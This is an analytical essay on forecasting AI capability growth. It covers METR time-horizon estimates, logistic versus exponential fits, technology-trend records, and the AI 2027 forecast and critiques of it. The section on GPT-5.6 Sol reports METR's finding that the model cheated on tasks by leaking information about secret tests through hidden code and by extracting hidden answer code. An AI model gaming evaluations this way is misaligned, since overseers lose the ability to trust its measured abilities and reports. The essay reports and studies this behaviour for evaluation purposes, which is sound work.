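Starting from the combined estimate of 8.2 hours for Opus 4.6, the 131-day trend predicts 11.3 hours two months later. With an error of half a doubling, that forecast gave a 16% chance of 16 hours or more. A forecaster who accepts the 16-hour lower bound as exact has to discard everything below it, and the median of what remains is about 18 hours. With an error of one doubling, the chance was 31% and the median of what remains is 23 hours. The result is higher than either forecaster expected, so both should raise their estimates, but how far above 16 hours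 they end up depends almost entirely on what they believed before.

Other measures led to opposite readings of Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to argue that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months, and asks whether a faster trend could be starting. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that outside estimates put the model on the trend that Epoch's index has followed since early 2024. Anthropic's version probably draws on more internal tests, which may make it more precise, but outsiders can't check those tests.

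If Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 12 hours, two months of ordinary progress at the 131-day doubling time would give 16.6 hours, and half a year's progress would give about 32. METR's bound of "at least 16" hours doesn't distinguish between the two.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can influence the rate of cheating.

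The horizon depends on how METR handles those runs. The last column combines each result with the trend, which rises from 8.2 hours in February to about 17 hours in late June, excluding Mythos.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Combined with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 15 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 18 hours |
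| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | |

Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which is probably too strict for some of them. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR without any data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper limit was more than a year of round-the-clock work.

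The two results that have intervals differ by a factor of six. Averaging each with the trend reduces the difference to a factor of 1.2, because the interval around the 71-hour result is so wide that the result gets only 4% of the weight. Allowing for the lopsided intervals changes the combined estimates to 16 and 21 hours.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

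Relying on the trend was reasonable for judging this one model, and the weighted average does much the same. But a judgment based on the trend isn't evidence that the trend still holds. The only independent support came from OpenAI's benchmark scores. We also can't tell from the measurement whether the forecast errors were still in the same direction, because 11.3 hours is below the 17-hour forecast and the other two results are above it.

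## The February 2026 paper that said the curve had already bent

Averaging a new measurement with the trend works only if the trend has the right shape. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania questioned whether METR's trend is exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and found that its midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months earlier.

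A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so less than one doubling remains after it. METR had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released shortly before that date, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released shortly after, which puts the ceiling at roughly 200 minutes. Taken literally, the fit implied that AI would never reach a four-hour time horizon.

### How the fit works

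Ge and colleagues used 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the formula

h = γ · 1 / (1 + e^−(δ₁·d + δ₂))

where h is a model's 50% horizon, d is its release date and γ is the ceiling. They chose the three parameters that minimise the squared error in minutes. The typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

METR, however, fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a twofold miss the same weight in 2019 as in 2025. An error measured in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. For example, a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 200 minutes and a midpoint on 6 June 2025, and that gives the correct value for o1, puts GPT-2's horizon at about 0.0002 seconds. METR's figure is 2 seconds, ten thousand times as long, yet the miss adds almost nothing to the error in minutes. The fit therefore describes 2024 and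 2025 well but is a poor guide to earlier years. This difference in weighting probably explains much of the disagreement with Kwa and colleagues, whose logistic fit had a midpoint far in the future.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the errors isn't fair, because the curves were optimised for different things and all of them were tested on the data used to fit them. Their list of models also leaves out Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had estimated at 289 minutes in December. That is above the implied ceiling, but METR's interval went down to 109 minutes, so it didn't rule the ceiling out.

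### How S-curves add up to an exponential

The paper's other model treats progress as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B is the ability of the base model, which comes from more data and larger models. R is the contribution of reasoning training and is zero for models without it. When Ge and colleagues gave each part its own logistic curve, the midpoint was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The midpoint for reasoning was therefore still four months away when the paper came out, whereas the single curve's midpoint had passed eight months earlier.

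The model's typical error was 14 minutes with logistic parts and 54 minutes with exponential parts, which Ge and colleagues took as evidence for logistic growth. But a model with two exponential parts can reproduce a single exponential by setting γ₂ close to zero, and METR's single exponential had an error of only 18 minutes. Most of the 54-minute error must therefore come from how Ge and colleagues fitted the model, which was to the results on individual tasks rather than to the horizons.

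The idea behind the model is still useful because it explains how growth can look exponential even when every technology behind it levels off. Suppose three technologies follow logistic curves with midpoints in periods 3, 6 and 9, and each multiplies ability by up to eight.

| Period | First technology | Second technology | Third technology | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
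| 2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 38 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 140 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 429 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 507 |

From period 2 to period 10, the product grows roughly fourfold every two periods, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Then the growth stops, because no fourth technology arrives. A fourth technology with its midpoint in period 12 would have raised the last value from 507 to about 2,300. But it would have added less than 2% in period 8, so nobody could have told from the curve then whether it was coming.

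Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of logistic curves, but unlike their fitted model, it assumes that all the technologies grow exponentially from the beginning. Growth then slows each time one of them passes its midpoint. With four technologies, the growth rate falls from four units to three, two, one and finally zero, so on a logarithmic scale the curve bends downward long before the last midpoint. Steady growth requires technologies that start late, as reasoning does in the fitted model.

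The airspeed record is an example of a series of stacked S-curves that stopped producing gains. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from Astral Codex Ten, describes three or four generations of engines that each improved until they reached their limits and a better type replaced them. The last type reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

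The two logistic curves below show why METR doesn't trust a ceiling fitted to early data. Both start at 5 minutes and initially double once per period, but one levels off at 20 hours and the other at 2,000 hours, about a working year.

| Period | Ceiling of 20 hours | Ceiling of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 75 minutes | 80 minutes |
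| 6 | 4.2 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 8 | 10 hours | 21 hours |
| 10 | 16 hours | 82 hours |
| 12 | 19 hours | 292 hours |

After six periods the curves differ by only a quarter, although one ceiling is a hundred times the other. They differ by a factor of two in period 8, when the lower curve has just passed its midpoint. At its midpoint, any logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling is at half the value of the exponential it began as. METR's error bars are usually at least a factor of two wide, so a single measurement can't show that a curve has reached its midpoint. Showing that would take several later measurements that fall further and further below the old line.

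*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's newer task results, found the same ambiguity in the real data. It compared four curves for ability over time: an exponential, two that speed up and one that levels off. All four predicted the task results about equally well, and adding the older models barely changed the comparison. But the curve that levels off almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the other three always reach it eventually.

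The ambiguity also weakens METR's case against a nearby ceiling. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best logistic fit can never have a larger error than the best exponential fit, by the same measure. METR calls the logistic a poor fit because it has seen no slowdown, but its data can show at most that the extra parameter isn't needed yet.

### Whether Claude Opus 4.6 refuted the paper

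Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex just as the paper appeared. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a blog post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes the two models as "effectively debunking the paper in real time". Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in a list of misjudged S-curves and cites a chart showing the next model far above the fitted curve.

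METR added time horizons for both models on 20 February, after their release, and its corrected estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 could be wrong by more than a factor of two. The paper's curve also used horizons measured on older tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the newer tasks, and raising the curve's implied ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5.2 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so it only just excludes that ceiling.

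The exponential trend with a doubling time of 131 days predicted 7.4 hours, and the logistic curve could predict at most 5.2. Given METR's measurement error, a reading of 12 hours is roughly two to four times as probable under the exponential. Someone who had thought the two curves equally likely should now give the exponential a probability of about 65% to 80%, which is a meaningful shift but far from enough to rule out the logistic curve.

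The evidence became much stronger in May, when METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, three times the adjusted ceiling. Together with the results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, that makes it very unlikely that the horizon was levelling off near 200 minutes. But these results are not evidence against an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 or 1,000 hours, because the measurements would have been almost the same under such a curve.

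The paper's results support its modest claim much better than its bold one. Ge and colleagues write that they aim "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to make a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Yet in the same abstract they also claim that the data does not support exponential growth, and a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Two models of the same data put the decisive midpoint a year apart, so forecasts from that data are fragile, including the forecast of a plateau.

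### How often technology trends continue

Even if a curve can't show when it will bend, the record of other technologies can show how often trends last. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From various past dates, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years by extending the trend of the previous five years, then compared them with what happened.

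They treat progress as a random walk with drift. Costs fall at a steady average rate, but each year's shock permanently moves the level from which later progress starts. If m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the yearly noise, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope. The slope error becomes larger once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. For METR's series, which starts in 2019, that threshold is about seven years. For a slope fitted only to models since 2024, it was about two years when METR published that fit.

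The squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good years tend to cluster together, as do bad years. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the formula matched the errors well. Up to 11 years ahead, progress was not significantly faster or slower than forecast. Further ahead, it was slightly slower. Forecasts improved with longer histories, up to the 16 years they tested in most detail. This is a reason to be cautious about Cotra's preference for the latest year's slope.

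The next table applies the corrected formula to four of the technologies, using each one's full record. The errors are typical sizes (one standard error), measured in halvings of cost, which correspond to doublings of a rising quantity.

| Technology | Time for cost to halve | Error one halving ahead | Three halvings | Ten halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 17 months | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
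| Hard disks | 14 months | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 18 months | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Solar modules | 6.9 years | 0.8 | 1.7 | beyond the tested range |

A forecast that transistor costs will fall a thousandfold, or about ten halvings, should usually be right to within a factor of four, or two halvings. The error grows as forecasts look further ahead, but it shrinks as a share of the forecast change, from 50% for one halving to 20% for ten.

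This record probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have identified them in advance. Only the transistor, hard-disk and DRAM series are long enough and fell fast enough, at their average rates, to test a forecast ten halvings ahead within 20 years. These series also measure costs in money, whereas the time horizon is a statistical estimate.

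Knowing what drives a trend may not help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts based on a product's cumulative production. These forecasts were only slightly better than those based on time, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. Simply extrapolating the trend also failed. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar energy would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its growth continued, although they warned that production is less likely than cost to stay exponential. In 2024, solar power supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, which is only part of its energy use. The best forecast would have been somewhere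 between the agency's projections and the extrapolation.

Processor clock speed has stopped growing exponentially. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, an increase of nearly ten doublings. Then the heat from faster switching became too hard to remove. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 gigahertz, while the old trend would have given more than 500. The earlier data showed no sign of a slowdown. Clock speed had doubled about every three and a half years at first, then about every two years in the final decade. Computing as a whole kept improving because manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip, another case of a new technology taking over from one at its limit.

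### Forecasts one, three and ten doublings ahead

Statisticians have a standard way to forecast a trend that will probably weaken at an unknown time. A damped trend, the deliberate counterpart of the damping people do by instinct, shrinks the expected growth by a constant factor φ at each step. If the latest growth is b per step, the total growth over k steps is

b · (φ + φ² + … + φ^k)

With φ = 1, this is a straight line. With φ = 0.9, each step adds 90% as much as the one before, and the total never exceeds 9b.

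Gardner and McKenzie found damping more accurate on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition organised by Spyros Makridakis. Damped trends also beat straight ones on the 3,003 series in his 2000 competition. Most of these series were from business and economics, and the forecasts went no more than 18 steps ahead. Technology costs seem to need less damping, since Farmer and Lafond found no significant slowdown for the first 11 years.

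Astral Codex Ten suggests another default for people who don't understand what drives a trend. It is Lindy's law, which gives even odds that a trend will last at least as long again as it already has. By this rule, a trend that has lasted N years has an x/(N + x) chance of changing within the next x years. The AI trend, counted from 2019, has a 22% chance of changing within two years. The rule assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the trend's life, and the result depends on when we say the trend began.

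Applied to METR's long-run trend, with seven years behind it and a doubling every seven months, these methods give the following.

| | One doubling ahead | Three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed on trend | 7 months | 21 months | 5.8 years |
| Growth without damping | 2-fold | 8-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Growth with φ = 0.98 per doubling | 2.0-fold | 7.4-fold | 500-fold |
| Growth with φ = 0.9 per doubling | 1.9-fold | 5.4-fold | 58-fold |
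| Chance of a change by then (Lindy's law) | 8% | 20% | 45% |

Even the stronger damping lowers a forecast one doubling ahead by only 7%, much less than METR's measurement error. A forecaster who expects an eventual S-curve therefore has almost no reason to depart from the trend over that distance. Ge and colleagues placed the midpoint in the past, and so predicted that growth would stop short of even the next doubling. That prediction would require strong evidence from outside the curve, such as a known limit on computing power or data.

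The forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.5 three doublings ahead and by a factor of 18 ten doublings ahead. The trend remains a good guide over the first three doublings, but by Lindy's law, the odds are almost even that it will have changed by the tenth. A forecast that far out depends mostly on the assumed damping, which seven years of data can't determine. Growth could also speed up, as it did for clock speed in the 1990s.

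## The AI 2027 forecast and the case for faster-than-exponential growth

Ge and colleagues thought that growth in task length would soon stop. In April 2025, ten months before their paper, a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave the technical case for that date in *Timelines Forecast*. They extended METR's trend, but gave a 40–45% probability to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

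### Why shrinking doubling times reach infinity

Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and every later one is shorter by a share r. The doublings then take T, T·(1 − r), T·(1 − r)² and so on, and the first n of them together take

t = T · (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r

As n grows, (1 − r)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T/r. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

Rearranging the formula gives T·(1 − r)^n = T − r·t. The left side is the length of the next doubling, so the doubling time falls in a straight line, by r months for every month that passes, and reaches zero at T/r. Solving for n gives the growth curve, where h₀ is the starting horizon:

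h = h₀ · 2^n, with n = log(1 − r·t/T) / log(1 − r)

If the time horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, the first doubling takes 4 months (T), and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (r), the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in March 2029.

| Months after November 2025 | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
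| 6 | 14 hours | 15 hours |
| 12 | 40 hours | 52 hours |
| 18 | 113 hours | 255 hours |
| 24 | 320 hours | 2,100 hours |
| 30 | 905 hours | 46,000 hours |
| 36 | 2,560 hours | 19 million hours |
| 40 | 5,100 hours | no value |

After a year the curves differ by a factor of 1.3, well within METR's measurement error. They don't differ by a factor of two until month 17, when the first curve is at 95 hours, about six times the longest horizon METR's tasks can measure reliably. The first curve reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 35 months, and the second after 24.

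The choice of r matters enormously for the end date and hardly at all for the first year.

| r | Horizon after one year | Months until 2,000 hours | Months until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 35 | never |
| 5% | 45 hours | 29 | 80 |
| 8% | 49 hours | 26 | 50 |
| 10% | 52 hours | 24 | 40 |
| 15% | 64 hours | 20 | 27 |

Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted their data better than a hyperbola, but this ruled out only an extreme case of faster-than-exponential growth. In a plain hyperbola, A/(B − t), each doubling takes half as long as the last, so r is 50%. A curve with an r of 10%, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, is much closer to the exponential.

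Running the example backwards gives a rough estimate of r from past progress. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, which is 13 doublings below five hours. At a constant four months each, those doublings would have taken 4.4 years. If each had been 10% shorter than the one before, ending at the same pace, they would have taken ten years. They took six to seven years, depending on which of GPT-2's two release dates is used, which would put r at 4% to 6% and the infinite point in the early 2030s. This estimate uses only two models and an assumed T, so it can't show that r is above zero.

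### What the 2025 model assumed

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as a system with which the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for each of its research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

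Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long a time horizon an AI would need on METR's kind of task to be a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half and Lifland's was ten years, which is 80 times as long, counting 2,000 working hours to a year. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, this difference adds 28 months to the forecast. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, it adds only 8 months, because the last six doublings are so short. The disagreement therefore affects the forecast much less if growth is faster than exponential.

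The model then speeds up progress again to account for AI helping with AI research. At the start, research on algorithms runs 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI, and this multiplier climbs as the superhuman coder gets closer. Computing power keeps growing at its own pace, and the model averages the two rates. The speedup applies to every curve, so even the one labelled exponential ends up growing faster than exponentially.

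Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method. Their overall medians, which also allowed for factors the model left out, were 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland.

### Reasons to expect the curve to bend upward

Cotra makes the most concrete argument for faster-than-exponential growth in the Planned Obsolescence essay that revised her forecast. A one-hour job, such as fixing one failing test, is nearly impossible to divide among several people because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has separate parts, but they keep affecting one another. A month-long job often goes fastest if several people each take a piece, and projects that need years of work almost always consist of smaller ones. Cotra compares these projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each.

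If long projects were just collections of shorter ones, an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks could complete them by having some copies plan and assign the work while others did it. Cotra mainly worries that splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. But she thinks this approach might work for many software projects, because AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more records than a human team would.

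The word "reliably" matters a lot here. A 2,000-hour project contains 25 pieces of 80 hours. If every piece has to succeed and each has an 80% chance, the whole project has a 0.4% chance of success. Each piece would need about a 97% chance to give the project even odds. Checking the pieces and redoing the failures would help only where a second attempt can succeed. In METR's data, a model that fails a task once usually fails it every time.

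Cotra's argument also implies a different growth curve from Lifland and Jurkovic's, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If tasks start to be divisible into shorter ones at around a week or two of work, the time horizon should grow at its usual rate up to that length and then shoot up. All of METR's reliable measurements are below that length.

Another argument begins with skilled people, who have no fixed limit on the length of task they can finish, given enough time. An AI that could do everything they can, at a success rate of at least 80%, would by definition have an infinite 80% horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential, because a constant doubling time never produces an infinite horizon. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes this argument from METR's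 original paper.

The response illustrates it with human programmers running at 100 times normal speed. Suppose a programmer at normal speed has only a 2% chance of completing some long task. The fast version can make 100 independent attempts in the same time and, if it can recognise a success, will have at least one 87% of the time, which is above 80% however long the task is. This assumes the 2% doesn't fall further as tasks get longer, but Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves noted in April that METR's human testers succeed less often on longer tasks.

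Even if the horizon does become infinite one day, growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then. The AI Futures Project calls this conceivable but unlikely. To explain why growth would speed up earlier, it argues that very long tasks all draw on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on scattered pieces of knowledge. An improvement in planning would then help with both a one-year task and a two-year task.

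Lifland estimated this from his own coding experience. He judged that each doubling in task length was about 7% easier than the last between a few hours and a few weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. He says this is not strong evidence, but his estimates are consistent with Cotra's view that the curve should bend mostly after tasks of a week or more.

The third reason is that AI may speed up AI research, which would make models improve faster on every kind of test. The other two reasons concern only how ability translates into task length. METR's November 2026 finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is therefore relevant only to the third reason.

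### titotal's critique and the replies

Lifland and Jurkovic described their curve in words and code but published no equation for it. In 2025, titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, derived the equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and used it to calculate the horizon for 2030. The result was a complex number with a negative real part, because the curve reaches infinity before 2030.

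titotal's main objection was that the starting horizon has no effect on when that point comes. T/r contains neither the starting horizon nor the target. With T at 4.5 months and r at 10%, the curve reaches infinity in 45 months even if the AI begins with a horizon of one nanosecond. A Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes in the full simulation, and superhuman coders still arrived most often in 2026.

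The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. It argues that the doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is, so a less capable AI is further back on the same curve. In the five-hour example, suppose the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was two and a half hours. If T stays at 4 months, the infinite point doesn't move. On the project's view, the AI first has to complete the previous doubling, which takes 4/0.9 months, so the infinite point comes about 4.4 months later.

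This is a good defence of the idea, but the original simulation still doesn't handle measurement error properly. A forecaster who observes a doubling time of four months and is unsure of the level will still enter the two numbers separately, and only the doubling time will affect the end date.

titotal also fitted two upward-bending curves to METR's 80% horizons. One was the AI 2027 curve with its parameters adjusted to the data, which gave a T of 4.6 months and an r of 8.4%. The other was a formula of titotal's own that never reaches infinity. The difference in fit was negligible, but the first gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the second a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that the data allow many different curves. It also accepted that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 was not strong evidence for its own, since a one-time switch to a faster exponential would look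 the same.

The dispute is therefore about the conceptual arguments, which titotal found too weak to justify a 40% probability. titotal suspects that year-long tasks are harder for language models than AI 2027 assumes, because the models learn from examples and have far fewer of year-long projects than of short jobs. An amateur can get through a one-week job by following tutorials, while a one-year job takes someone with years of experience. The AI Futures Project conceded that its reasoning in April had been underdeveloped, but after more thought it wanted to put more than 45% on faster-than-exponential growth.

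The other criticisms were about how the model worked, and the authors conceded more on these. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022, mostly because AI was helping with research. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI had sped up research on algorithms by 3–30%. The discrepancy came from a mistake in the code. For an AI halfway to a superhuman coder, the authors had meant the research multiplier to be 1.87 in a typical run, but the program produced 3.06. Correcting the mistake made the median date nine months later.

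titotal found, too, that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model. Its caption gave an r of 15% instead of 10%, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. Kokotajlo had posted a new model's result on a version of this graph and called it consistent with the prediction. Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the model.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After all the critics' corrections and a few by the authors themselves, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a redesigned model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it projected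 less help from AI in the years before that. The new model still assumed that each doubling takes less time than the last, with a median r of 8%.

An error of more than two years is large for a forecast known for a particular year. But the corrections changed other parts of the forecast and left the upward-bending curve almost unchanged, so anyone who rejected the curve in 2025 has the same reasons to reject it now.

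### How the forecast has held up

AI 2027 made enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real progress with the scenario on each measure, and estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

The results vary a lot between predictions. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model had 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure is an average over categories. Averaging over the individual predictions instead gives 75%, mostly because 7 of the 15 were about computing power. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90% and used 75% as its working figure.

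In the formula, running at 75% of the pace makes every doubling take a third longer. A T of 4.5 months becomes 6, and the infinite point moves from 45 months after the start to 60. Even with this kind of slowdown, growth is still faster than exponential.

Progress on the 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and 0.66 times as fast as in the misdrawn graph. The first number is almost no evidence for an upward-bending curve over an exponential one, because both predict similar horizons for December 2025. With the model's median settings and no help from AI research, the exponential version gives 60 minutes and the upward-bending version gives 65.

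The end of 2026 is a much harder test. In the same run of the model, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May. The horizon would have to double about every six weeks to reach 120 hours by 31 December. METR's tasks couldn't confirm a 120-hour horizon, but a measured 80% horizon of 10 or 20 hours at the end of the year would show that this run was too fast.

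The AI Futures Project now relies less on time horizons. It explained in its August update that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, and that people disagree so strongly about the upward bend that their forecasts differ widely. It prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently makes them twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

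This method doesn't rely on a curve reaching infinity, and its target is easier to interpret, but its inputs are less reliable than METR's. They come partly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up, and Kokotajlo thinks those staff probably overestimate it. The authors found it encouraging that this method, the time horizon and company revenue all gave similar dates. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, so the agreement is only weak evidence for those dates.

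### Whether the speed-up lies in the models or in the unit

The August update also forecasts that, unless AI research speeds up, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) will keep rising in a straight line, by about 15 points a year, as developers multiply their computing power and improve their algorithms. This is compatible with the upward-bending curve, which is measured in hours. The update forecasts that the same models will improve steadily in points and faster than exponentially in hours.

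The two are consistent because hours and points are different units. If the ECI rises 15 points a year and the time horizon doubles every four months, each doubling takes 5 points. If that number stays fixed, linear growth in points means exponential growth in hours. But if each doubling takes 10% fewer points than the last (5, then 4.5, then 4.05), infinitely many doublings take only 50 points in total. The index would gain those 50 points in 40 months, and the time horizon would then be infinite, even though the models had kept improving at the same rate in points.

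Cotra's argument about dividing up tasks is essentially that if a four-week task is hardly harder than a two-week task, a small gain in ability doubles the horizon. But if long projects demand something that short ones don't, growth in the horizon could slow even while the models improve as fast as ever.

METR's tasks already contain one easy stretch. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, whereas METR assumes an even rise in its formula. To test that assumption, the statisticians split the tasks into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. A flexible curve shared by all 26 AI models did better on average than a version of METR's method by all twelve of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

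In true hours, progress should therefore have looked explosive for a while as models passed through the easy stretch, and then returned to normal.

METR's published chart hardly shows this. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours. When they stretched and shifted these estimates to fit METR's scale, the results almost exactly matched METR's values, with a correlation of 0.998. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises evenly, so it spreads the sudden jump over the whole range and measures something close to ability, expressed in hours. Nguyen and Fithian think this number is still valuable but shouldn't be called a time horizon if difficulty rises unevenly.

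The choice of unit therefore seems to explain little of the past speed-up. The steeper rise in METR's chart since 2024 corresponds to a steeper rise in the models' ability on these tasks, and Epoch AI found a similar speed-up in its index, the ECI. These results don't prove that the models improved faster in some deeper sense, because both ability scales come from a formula that turns success rates into points, and a different formula would space the points differently. The ECI also uses tests that people design with the current models in mind.

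The unit could matter far more in the future. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so the curve relating task time to difficulty is unknown beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for it to stay straight, and they sketch a possible future in which it flattens and then steepens again. A flat stretch starting at 80 hours would produce the jump that Cotra describes, and a steep stretch would look like the plateau that Ge and colleagues predicted. METR's formula would not reveal either, since it fits a straight line to whatever tasks are used.

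A sudden rise in the time horizon would matter even if it came entirely from measuring in hours, because being able to hand a year-long project to an AI is useful to a company however many ECI points made the difference. But the two explanations lead to different expectations about everything else. If long software projects are easy to divide, the time horizon will rise sharply while the ECI keeps climbing by about 15 points a year, and other kinds of work may see no change. If AI is speeding up AI research, the ECI should start to climb faster too.

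## METR's November 2026 finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up

METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to see whether progress there had sped up, and published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

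The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes some private benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said the past year's gains matched those of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

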